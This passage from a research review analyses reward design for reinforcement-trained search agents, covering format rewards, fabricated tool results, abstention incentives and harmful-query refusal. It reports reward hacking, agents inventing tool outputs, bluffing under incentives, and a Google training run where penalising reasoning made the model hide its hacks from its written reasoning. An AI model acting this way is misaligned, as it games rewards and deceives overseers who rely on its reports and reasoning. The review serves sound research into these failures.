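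The researchers fixed this with a template that has no instruction to think. Its instructions are to search if the model needs outside knowledge and to use the results directly to produce the answer. Training remained stable with this template, and the average score rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Thinking required | Thinking not required |
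|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.451 | 0.463 |
| TriviaQA | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| PopQA | 0.434 | 0.458 |
| HotpotQA | 0.361 | 0.427 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.386 | 0.360 |
| MuSiQue | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| Bamboogle | 0.406 | 0.453 |
| Average | 0.403 | 0.422 |

HotpotQA and Bamboogle account for more than four fifths of the shorter template's gain, and the thinking template did better on two of the four multi-hop sets. The original Search-R1, which also required thinking, averaged 0.431, higher than either run here, but Xu and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The evidence that the shorter template stabilises training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the model more accurate.

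The paper also reports that rollouts with more reasoning were less often correct. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, and the paper acknowledges that such factors may affect the result.

Since the reward in these runs was exact match only, the template was enough to start the growth in tags. A format reward might have restrained it. Jin and colleagues' checker requires each think block to be followed by a search or an answer, so the Jaguars rollout would fail at its second block. *SATQuest* (2025), which trains models on logic puzzles, uses a simpler rule adapted from the open-source library Open-R1. The rule gives 0.25 for each of four tags (opening and closing think, opening and closing answer) that occurs exactly once, so a rollout with a second think block would lose half the format reward.

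Neither rule would prevent a model from padding a single think block, but a reward for longer reasoning doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on school mathematics with a reward that gave 3 points for at least three lines of thinking, whether or not the answer was right. On 1,319 test problems, the trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (0.63 against 0.51). Padding with blank lines would probably not produce this pattern. However, the model had little reason to pad, because many of these problems need three lines of working anyway and the reward gave nothing for a fourth.

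### Answers without reasoning, and reasoning outside the tags

A model can also put the answer in the think block without any reasoning, or reason outside the block. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to prevent both in models that answer multiple-choice medical questions without a search engine. In one of their examples, about a patient with itchy, watery eyes, the think block contains only the statement that the most appropriate treatment is ketotifen eye drops, and the answer "B" follows. In another, the model works through the options step by step before it opens a think tag.

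Here the format was part of the reward, together with a penalty for each behaviour:

r = R − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × text before the think tag

The reward R is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 if both are wrong. The published formula doesn't cover right answers in the wrong format. One penalty applies when the model gives its answer early, in the think block. To detect this, a program converts the think block into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. A second, fixed penalty applies when too many words come before the think tag.

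One study trained two 3-billion-parameter instruct models on 1,000 medical exam questions from MedQA. It tested the models on another 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, MedQA | Violations, MedQA | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Violations, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | none | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| | without penalties | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
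| | with penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | none | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| | without penalties | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| | with penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The penalties reduced Qwen's violations on both tests, but they reduced Llama's only on the familiar questions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama with penalties had the most violations and the lowest accuracy of the three versions. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.035, so even Qwen's gain from 0.34 to 0.40 could be chance.

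The same rules defined the penalties and counted the violations, so a model could lower its count by avoiding the listed phrases. Bin Tarek and Beheshti found early answers in at most 1% of responses even without the penalties. Too much text before the think tag was more common, and the penalties reduced it from 13% of responses to 2%. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can move text into the right place, but it provides little evidence about whether a penalty can make a model reason before it answers.

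Jin and colleagues' checker would already reject reasoning placed before the first think tag. *SATQuest* penalises it in proportion to its length, using a second reward equal to the share of the response that falls within the required layout. A long passage outside the tags therefore lowers this reward more than a stray word does. The ketotifen response would pass both checks.

The early-answer penalty would be a poor fit for a search agent. Once the agent has read a passage that contains the answer, its last think block should name that answer. VERITAS rewards this, but a penalty for phrases such as "the correct answer is" could discourage it.

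### Searches that add nothing

Like think blocks, search calls can have the right format but no meaningful content. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, researchers at the University of Virginia trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct models with GRPO, using exact match as the reward. They prompted the models to use Search-R1's tags but did not reward format. They counted three kinds of failure: not searching at all, repeating a query word for word, and making an invalid search, meaning one with broken tags or a meaningless query such as a blank space.

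For the 3-billion-parameter model, 23.36% of rollouts contained at least one of these failures. Those rollouts retrieved the answer 43.23% of the time, compared with 64.48% for the rest. For the larger model, these rates were 37.43% and 67.92%. Part of the difference may come from harder questions, since a model is more likely to repeat a query when the first attempt finds nothing.

The paper also gives exact-match scores for the smaller model of 19.78% when a failure occurred and 52.04% when none did. Weighted by how often failures occurred, these scores would give an overall accuracy of 44.5%, but the paper reports 36.00%, although its retrieval figures are consistent.

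A format reward would catch only some of these failures. Jin and colleagues' checker rejects broken tags but accepts rollouts that never search or that repeat a query. It would also accept a blank query if the search program responded to it. *Router-R1* (2025), which trains a model to send questions to other language models, has a format rule that rejects blank queries and queries that don't name a valid model.

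Even a perfect check for all three failures would miss most of the rollouts that did not retrieve the answer. Only a third of these rollouts from the smaller model, and a fifth from the larger model, contained one of the failures. The searches in the rest had no formal faults.

The Virginia researchers' fix, DeSA, trains the model in two stages. In the first, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer, regardless of what the model answers. In the second, the model is rewarded when its final answer exactly matches a reference answer.

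| 3-billion-parameter model | Exact match only | DeSA, after stage 1 | DeSA, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a search failure | 23.36% | 14.60% | 6.96% |
| Answer retrieved | 59.50% | 62.55% | 64.50% |
| Exact match | 36.00% | 29.2% | 40.33% |

The first stage can run too long. After about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while retrieval kept improving, because the reward no longer encouraged good answers. Starting the second stage after this drop made that stage slower and less stable.

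The researchers also penalised the failures directly, subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward of any rollout that contained one. This reduced the failure rate after that stage to 5.09%, compared with 14.60% without the penalty. But the model then retrieved fewer answers during training, and its final accuracy, averaged over the seven test sets, was 0.347 instead of 0.363. Combining the retrieval and exact-match rewards in a single stage gave an average accuracy of 0.350.

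DeSA improved the searches and the answers but not the reasoning between them, which scored low on faithfulness. Neither of its training stages rewards the model for discussing what it found.

### Invented search results

If a format requires search results, a model could satisfy it by writing the results itself. Search-R1's training loop and Jin and colleagues' checker together prevent this, but a check on the text alone would not. The format rules printed in *Router-R1* require an information block for every search block, but they don't require the program to have written it. The token mask could make up for this missing requirement.

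Some models invent tool results when the system lets them keep writing after a tool request. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports tests of 13 existing models in such a system. In 462 of 469 failed runs in which a proprietary model's tool never ran, the model had written the tool request and its final answer together. The program prioritized the final answer and ended the run, so the answer stated a result the model had predicted rather than received from the tool.

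Among runs with a wrong result, the share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates apply to each model as run in this system. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, issued tool calls in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% with native function calling. The tests involved no training, so a format reward in the experiment can't explain the fabrications. The obvious fix is to stop the model after each request.

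Training can also increase hallucinated tool use. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call tools, and tested it every 100 steps on tasks for which it had no tool or only an irrelevant one. The model's rate of hallucinated tool use rose along with its reward on ordinary tool tasks. The experiment did not vary the parts of the reward, so it can't show whether the format reward contributed.

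Stopping the model at the right moment doesn't help when the tool returns incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that accepted a plausible fragment and invented the rest. DeepSeek's model fabricated the least overall but still did so in 27.2% of the runs with partial data. Across the models, agents repeated the faulty call in only 55 of 609 such runs. The researchers added a monitor that compares an agent's claims with the tool's output and catches inventions that contradict it. The monitor misses most inventions based on truncated data, because they agree with what the agent received. An information-think score has the same weakness, because reasoning can be faithful to a passage that omits the crucial fact.

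An outcome reward doesn't discourage an invented step if the final answer is right, though a rubric that checks citations, such as THUDM's, can.

### Rewards that read the reasoning

Unlike a format check, VERITAS and the early-answer penalty depend on what the model writes in its think blocks. The model can therefore earn reward by changing how it describes its behaviour without changing the behaviour.

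In October 2026, Google reported a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

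| | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often the terms appeared, not in the number of hacks the model discussed openly. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, most of the change was an increase in unmentioned hacks.

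In a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result doesn't apply to a format reward that checks only layout, because a model can't increase that reward by leaving something out of its reasoning. Jin and colleagues' format-trained model also wrote reasoning that revealed little about its answers, but it was not rewarded for concealing anything.

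The risk does apply to rewards for content. A penalty for early answers may teach a model to avoid certain phrases, and a reward for faithful reasoning may teach it to summarise passages that it then doesn't use. VERITAS also made the model slightly more accurate, which suggests the change was not purely cosmetic. But VERITAS rewarded reasoning that agreed with the evidence, whereas the model could avoid Google's penalty by hiding its behaviour, so the two cases may develop differently.

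A program can detect some behaviour, such as a missing search or a repeated query, from the transcript without reading the think blocks, so the model can't avoid a penalty for it by rewording its reasoning. A developer can also measure the faithfulness of the reasoning during training without including it in the reward. Such a measurement could have exposed the drop in think-answer faithfulness from 0.808 to 0.150, which the accuracy scores did not show.

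## What the reward pays for guessing, admitting ignorance and refusing

A search agent that has found nothing useful can guess or say that it doesn't know. Under Jin and colleagues' four-case reward, a guess in a valid layout that is right with probability p earns on average

λ_f + (1 − λ_f)p

"I don't know" between answer tags counts as a wrong answer in a valid format, so it receives a reward of λ_f. A guess in the same format has a higher expected reward whenever its probability of being right, p, is above zero. At λ_f = 0.2, a guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.24 on average, compared with 0.20 for "I don't know".

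The format bonus doesn't create the incentive to guess, because both responses receive it. The expected reward for guessing is higher by (1 − λ_f)p, slightly less than the difference of p under an outcome reward alone.

The bonus does matter if the model admits ignorance in plain prose, without answer tags. In the six-level reward of Yang and colleagues, such a response earns 0, while a wrong answer in valid tags earns at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives wrong answers in valid tags in four of a group's five rollouts, and in the fifth says without tags that it found nothing. GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.5 and the admission −2.0. Under exact match alone, all five would score zero, so there would be no update. Xu and colleagues' penalty for missing answers has a similar effect.

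To make abstaining pay whenever the model's confidence is below some threshold t, a developer has to reward it with

λ_f + (1 − λ_f)t

For λ_f = 0.2 and t = 0.3, this is 0.44, which is 0.24 more than the reward for a wrong answer. The layout also needs an agreed phrase for abstaining so that the program can detect it.

A developer can get the same effect by penalising wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w, guessing earns more than abstaining on average only when p is above w / (1 + w). Adding w to all three scores and dividing by 1 + w gives 1, w / (1 + w) and 0, so the penalty is equivalent to rewarding abstention with w / (1 + w). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 0.1 sets it at about 9%.

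### Abstention under ordinary rewards

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested search agents on questions whose answers they had removed from the search collection, so the correct response was to abstain. When the prompt allowed abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1's exact-match reward, it abstained on between 3% and 14% in three runs. Abstention can therefore fall sharply without a format reward, since Search-R1's reward doesn't include one.

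The untrained model's 47% abstention rate was not a sign of good judgment, though. Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model must have declined many questions whose answers it could have looked up.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, found a similar drop in the agent of Chen and colleagues, whose reward includes a small consolation for correct format. They used 80 multi-hop questions and a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Their percentages correspond to these counts:

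| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After search training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

Training produced eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. (The paper gives the last rate as 3.65%, but 3 out of 80 is 3.75%.)

Abstention can also fall sharply without reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions models left unanswered when they had no search engine. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, a version with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples left 102, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that these models all attempted, accuracy was 12.5%, 10.5% and 10.0%, so the versions that answered more questions were not more accurate. If the training examples nearly always end in an answer, imitating them could suppress abstention as much as a reward that gives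 it no credit.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is a three-way reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer with a two-way reward that scores abstentions as wrong. Its models answered from documents fetched in advance, so they were not search agents. The three-way reward lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers from 47.7% of questions to 18.8%, but it also lowered right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. Some loss is built into this reward, because a model that is 40% sure of an answer scores better on average by abstaining, even though 40% of such answers would have been right.

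A much smaller reward for abstaining can do far more damage. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search with GRPO, giving a reward of 0.05 for abstaining. By the arithmetic above, this should encourage abstaining only when the chance of success is below 5%, but the trained model abstained on 99.9% of test questions. When trained without this reward, the model abstained on 1.7% and answered 49.3% correctly.

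Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and note that abstaining is easier than a long search. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another cause. When a group has no right answer, the division amplifies a tiny reward for abstaining, as it does a tiny format bonus. One abstention among 16 rollouts, the group size in this study, gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. *EchoSpec* derives the same effect for penalties on wrong answers and reports a run consistent with it. With ordinary GRPO and a penalty of only 0.1, abstention on answerable questions reached 61–79% within 50 steps. Without the division, abstention rose gradually as the penalty increased.

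Training the model to search beforehand also prevents the total collapse. When Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 transcripts from a stronger model, a fixed reward of 0.2 led it to abstain on 23.9% of questions. Accuracy still fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

#### Rewards that depend on the question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, pays more for abstaining on questions that the model usually fails. They estimate the success rate p for each training question in advance and set the reward for abstaining at

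1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, worked best at 0.2. The reward for abstaining is then about 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate and 0.21 on one with a 30% success rate. Abstaining earns a higher reward on average than answering when the success rate is below about 25%. During training, the method also lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raises it if the model abstains less often.

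*BAPO* estimates a question's difficulty from its eight rollouts, adding 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of them is right. The more often the model abstains, the higher the expected reward for abstaining, because the other seven rollouts are less likely to include a right answer. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the other seven all attempt an answer, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the success rate is below about 15%. If the other seven all abstain, that threshold rises to 50%.

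This feedback may explain why the rule was not enough by itself. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the rule alone abstained on 35.2% of questions and answered 37.8% correctly, while one trained with ordinary GRPO answered 45.1% correctly. *BAPO* therefore normally withholds the bonus until accuracy stops improving, and afterwards withholds it on questions where the rollouts give many different answers. With these restrictions, the model abstained on 16.8% of questions and answered 44.8% correctly. With a fixed bonus of 0.5, given whether or not another rollout was right, it abstained on 53.1% and answered 30.6% correctly.

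#### The cost in right answers

| Method and model | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, abstention method | Precision, ordinary reward | Precision, abstention method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL*, Llama 8B | 52.2 | 44.4 | 52 | 70 |
| *TruthRL*, Qwen 7B | 47.9 | 37.6 | 49 | 72 |
| AWA-RL, Qwen 7B after fine-tuning | 55.2 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 66.2 |
| *BAPO*, Qwen 7B | 51.7 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
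| *BAPO*, Qwen 14B | 56.6 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 65.7 |
| *EchoSpec*, Qwen 7B | 36.5 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 47.1 |

*All figures in per cent. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted answers that are right. The studies use different tests and graders, so only figures in the same row are comparable.*

Every method lost some right answers but avoided many more wrong ones. Per 100 questions, AWA-RL's agent gave about 2 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones than the ordinary agent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The *EchoSpec* comparison also includes changes other than the reward, because its agent first learned from example searches and then trained on altered copies of the collection.

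*BAPO*'s agents did not always abstain on the right questions. The ordinary agent failed all five attempts at about three quarters of the questions they declined, but it answered each of the others correctly at least once.

Abstention may also depend on the conditions of training. *EchoSpec* tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions with deleted evidence, and the agent never explicitly abstained in the audited test set. In 59.6% of those runs, it was still requesting another search when it reached the limit of four. AWA-RL's training had allowed up to 20 turns, so the agent may have learned to abstain only after a longer search. *EchoSpec*'s own Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and on 27.8% with the evidence intact, a gap hardly larger than in models without this training. Its Llama agent did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

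### When training leads to bluffing

The response with the highest expected score depends on the success rate, which changes during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when one response has a guaranteed reward and another is rewarded only if a program can confirm it.

In one task, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. Calling it correct earns a reward of b without any check. Calling it buggy earns r only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. For example, one function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression uses n − 2 instead of n − 1, and the model has to find an input that exposes the error. If it succeeds with probability p, the honest attempt earns pr on average. Bluffing by calling the buggy function correct earns more when b is larger than pr.

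The same comparison applies to abstention, with "I don't know" as the response with a guaranteed reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with the scores 1, 0 and −w. The model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so abstaining on everything should become the better policy at

w = p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.3

With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, although the formula predicts a collapse.

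Bottman and Oblomkov attribute such exceptions to two competing effects of training. Bluffs or abstentions become more common, but the remaining attempts also succeed more often. If the success rate rises fast enough, honest attempts become the better choice before they disappear. They tested this on a logic task with a control that rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Just below the threshold, at pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the real check recovered, while all four with random rewards collapsed. They did not run this control for abstention.

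Raising the reward for the honest response helps only up to a point. At pr/b = 3, the two code models found most bugs but accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training.

The order of training also matters. One model for the logic task was trained first on a reward given only for confirmed answers, then on one that increased the incentive to bluff. It remained at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same base model was trained on the second reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. *BAPO*'s delay and Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning follow a similar order, since both let the model get better at answering before it can earn much reward for abstaining.

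The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and none searched. The experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by it moves the threshold, so a developer can't simply apply pr/b = 1 to an ordinary GRPO run.

### Refusing harmful requests

Refusing a harmful request differs from admitting ignorance because the model may know the answer. Yang and colleagues tested whether search training weakens such refusals. They trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model only on harmless questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They then gave the models harmful requests and had a judge model score the responses.

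In ordinary use, refusal scores stayed about the same, at 92.5% against 91.8% for Qwen and 97.1% against 96.2% for Llama. These scores average how strongly a model refused, and are not the share of requests it refused. The trained agents often kept their habit from instruction tuning of searching for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of the act.

The Llama agent nevertheless sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search. A test of only the final response can therefore miss unsafe behaviour earlier in the rollout. Yang and colleagues also found that the caution inherited from instruction tuning was fragile under pressure.

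#### A penalty on the internal representation

Their repair uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They identified a direction in these activations that separates harmful from harmless searches. During training, a frozen copy of the original instruct model processes the transcript up to the point where a query begins. The more its activations point in the harmful direction, the more the rollout loses:

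r = task reward − 16 × max(0, alignment with the harmful direction)

The training questions were still harmless, but 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, which was enough for the penalty to have an effect. Within 200 steps, the safety scores returned to the instruct models' level, with little loss of accuracy. The penalty added 0.3% to the computation per step.

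The developer doesn't have to collect harmful training examples, and the model can't lower the penalty by changing the frozen copy. However, the model could still learn to write text that the copy misjudges. Yang and colleagues tested the fix against the same kind of pressure that had revealed the problem, but leave open whether it would hold up against attempts to defeat the penalty itself.

They also trained a model on harmful requests with the penalty but no task reward. The model either stopped searching or sent the placeholder word "query". No response could score above zero in that run, and both behaviours presumably avoided the penalty. A format reward would not have prevented this, because neither behaviour breaks the required layout.

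### Is the format reward to blame?

Yang and colleagues did not compare training with and without a format reward. They blame the models' tendency to write queries that mirror the request. The outcome reward favours such queries because they tend to find the answer when the question is harmless, whereas instruction tuning had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a different search. Their reward also gives extra credit for retrieval, which could strengthen this tendency.

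The format reward could also contribute by scoring a plain-prose refusal below any answer in valid tags. But the training questions were harmless and gave the model little reason to refuse, so the habit of always producing a tagged answer would have to carry over from those questions to harmful requests. Refusal scores stayed level in ordinary use, which suggests that it mostly didn't.

One control run may be indirect evidence against format as the main cause. Yang and colleagues replaced the harmful direction with a random one, and the penalty was then zero on all 30,016 training queries. They describe the task reward in the repair as exact match. If they mean that literally, this run was ordinary training without a format reward, and its queries were still no safer than those of the run without a penalty. But "exact match" could be shorthand for the six-level reward, in which case the run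 is not evidence about format either way.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same instruct model on the same questions with four rewards: exact match alone, exact match with a format reward, exact match with a retrieval bonus, and all three together. Where the format reward is used, its check would have to accept only tagged answers, as it does now. A fifth run could use the full reward but also accept a plain-prose refusal or admission of ignorance as valid format. Each reward would need several runs, since Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They would then compare refusals, harmful queries and abstention on questions with deleted evidence, at checkpoints with similar accuracy.

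If harmful queries increased equally under all the rewards, the more likely cause would be the outcome reward or search training in general. A further run with supervised fine-tuning on successful searches could distinguish between these two causes, because Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone can remove abstention. If refusals weakened only when the reward included format, and recovered in the fifth run, the cause would be a layout that has no place for a refusal.

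## Teaching the format in stages or without a reward

A developer can get valid rollouts without rewarding format throughout training. They can focus the reward on format only at the start, or teach the format beforehand with supervised training. They can also block invalid tokens during generation or skip faulty rollouts during training.

### Searching first, answering later

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages, using a variant of REINFORCE. Stage 1 ignores whether the answer is right:

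r = 0.5 × [searched at least once] + 0.5 × [valid]

In Stage 2, searching earns nothing by itself, and bad format costs two points:

r = F1 − 2 × [invalid]

A valid rollout has its thinking, queries and short final answer in the right tags, and contains no garbled text or search results that the model made up. Song and colleagues tightened these rules during development, after models had found ways around them.

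The questions were sorted by how many attempts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed to answer them with a search engine. Medium questions took 10 to 20 attempts, and difficult ones took more than 20.

| | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, difficult | 2WikiMultihopQA, medium | 2WikiMultihopQA, difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 200 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 350 |
| Stage 2 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 1,087 | 2,500 | 8,148 |

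Stage 1 makes one pass through the data with 16 rollouts per question, which comes to 5,600 rollouts, about 4% of the total. A model can still learn a lot from a reward that ignores correctness. In *MCP Bridge* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to write readable tool calls reached an F1 of 67.1% at choosing tools, compared with 67.4% with the full reward.

When Song and colleagues left out Stage 1, the Llama model answered directly and never searched. They give no scores for this run and don't report the same test for Qwen. The result is consistent with the Stage 1 reward, which gives a valid rollout 1 if it searches and 0.5 if it doesn't. The model therefore gets used to searching before Stage 2 can reward answers from memory.

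Stage 2 still pays for format. Adding 2 to every score and dividing by 3 gives

r = ⅓ × F1 + ⅔ × [valid]

This is Jin and colleagues' four-case reward with F1 in place of exact match and a format weight of 0.67. A perfect answer in an invalid format scores −1, which is lower than the score for a completely wrong answer in a valid format. Jin and colleagues found that weights this large reduced accuracy, but their models had to learn the format and the task together. Here the model learns the format in Stage 1, so the penalty should apply to few rollouts afterwards.

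Song and colleagues also varied the answer reward when training Qwen2.5-7B-Base. They tried two alternatives to F1, both of which gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Answer reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Answer contains the reference | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

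*Percentage of answers that contain the reference.*

They consider exact match too strict, but Xu and colleagues got better results from exact match than from plain F1. Replacing the difficult training questions with medium ones lowered the average from 60.8 to 58.8 and led to fewer searches. The average was 54.6 after training on HotpotQA alone and 43.6 after training on 2WikiMultihopQA alone.

### Learning from example rollouts

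Supervised fine-tuning can teach the format before reinforcement learning starts. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes this approach for a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba. After further pretraining their model on agent data, the developers had strong open models write complete rollouts with thoughts and tool calls, and kept only those that passed a strict filter. They then trained their model to reproduce these rollouts, first with contexts of up to 40,000 tokens and then up to 128,000.

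The reward in the reinforcement learning stage was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developers left out a format reward because the model had already learned the format during fine-tuning, but they don't report a comparison with training that included one. Other developers keep a format reward after fine-tuning. *O-Researcher* (2026), which writes research reports, gives format a weight of 0.2.

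Fine-tuning has drawbacks besides the work of collecting examples. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) points out that a model trained on a teacher's rollouts can't improve on them by trial and error. The examples may also narrow how the model reasons. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code, without fine-tuning it first. They compared its correct solutions with those of ReTool, an agent that had been fine-tuned first. Their model built up solutions progressively in 46.5% of cases, against 18.9% for ReTool, and corrected errors in 38.0%, against 25.8%. But ReTool scored higher on the AIME 2024 competition problems (67.0 against 59.9), and it had started from a model specialised in mathematics, which could also explain the difference in how the two reasoned.

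*ToolRL* (2025) compares training with and without fine-tuning more directly. Its models learned general tool calling and then answered Bamboogle questions with a web search tool. The fine-tuning used 400 examples, and the GRPO reward included a format term in both cases.

| Instruct model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 20.8 | 24.8 | 38.4 | 44.0 |
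| Qwen2.5, 3B | 52.0 | 54.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 69.6 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 34.4 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 52.0 |

*Accuracy on Bamboogle in per cent.*

GRPO alone did best with every model. Fine-tuning more than halved the largest model's accuracy, and GRPO didn't restore it. The fine-tuned model searched 3.70 times per question, against 1.63 with GRPO alone. *ToolRL* suggests that the fine-tuned models memorised their examples. Fine-tuning the largest model on a larger set of 4,000 examples didn't prevent the problem, as its accuracy was still only 30.4%.

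#### When the format doesn't last

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the format. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up facts in a database through four unfamiliar commands. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 rollouts that a program had built from known solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. After this training, none of the model's 3,531 test rollouts were valid.

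The fine-tuned model made 4.96 calls per question, almost the limit of five turns, and answered only 0.1% of the questions correctly. It seems to have learned how to make calls but not when to stop and answer, so the outcome reward had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

A second reward gave credit for using different commands and getting results, but not for the overall layout. The model reached 32.2% exact match at step 100. By step 150 it was putting search tags inside its think blocks, and by step 250 its score was close to zero. Raising the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.25 kept training stable beyond step 400. The penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. This can preserve the format without a format reward, but it also limits useful changes.

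Sun and Kazakov had more success with better examples. They collected 14,082 rollouts from that more stable agent, all with correct answers, productive tool calls and valid format. They fine-tuned a new copy of the model on these, then trained it with the second reward. It was still stable at step 500, and four runs averaged 40.2% exact match. Leaving out the 5,000 program-built examples made little difference. However, this method needs an agent that already works reasonably well.

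### Restricting what the model can write

An instruct model needs less format training if it can use a call format it already knows, such as the native tool calls in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. A familiar format makes valid calls likely but doesn't guarantee them.

Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure for each token:

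1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. A program checks which tokens could continue the text without breaking the rules.
3. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain, in proportion to their probabilities.

The rules for a search agent could come from Jin and colleagues' state machine, which allows only a search tag or an answer tag after a think block. Suppose the model gives plain text a probability of 60%, an answer tag 30% and a search tag 10%. Blocking plain text raises the answer tag to 75% and the search tag to 25%.

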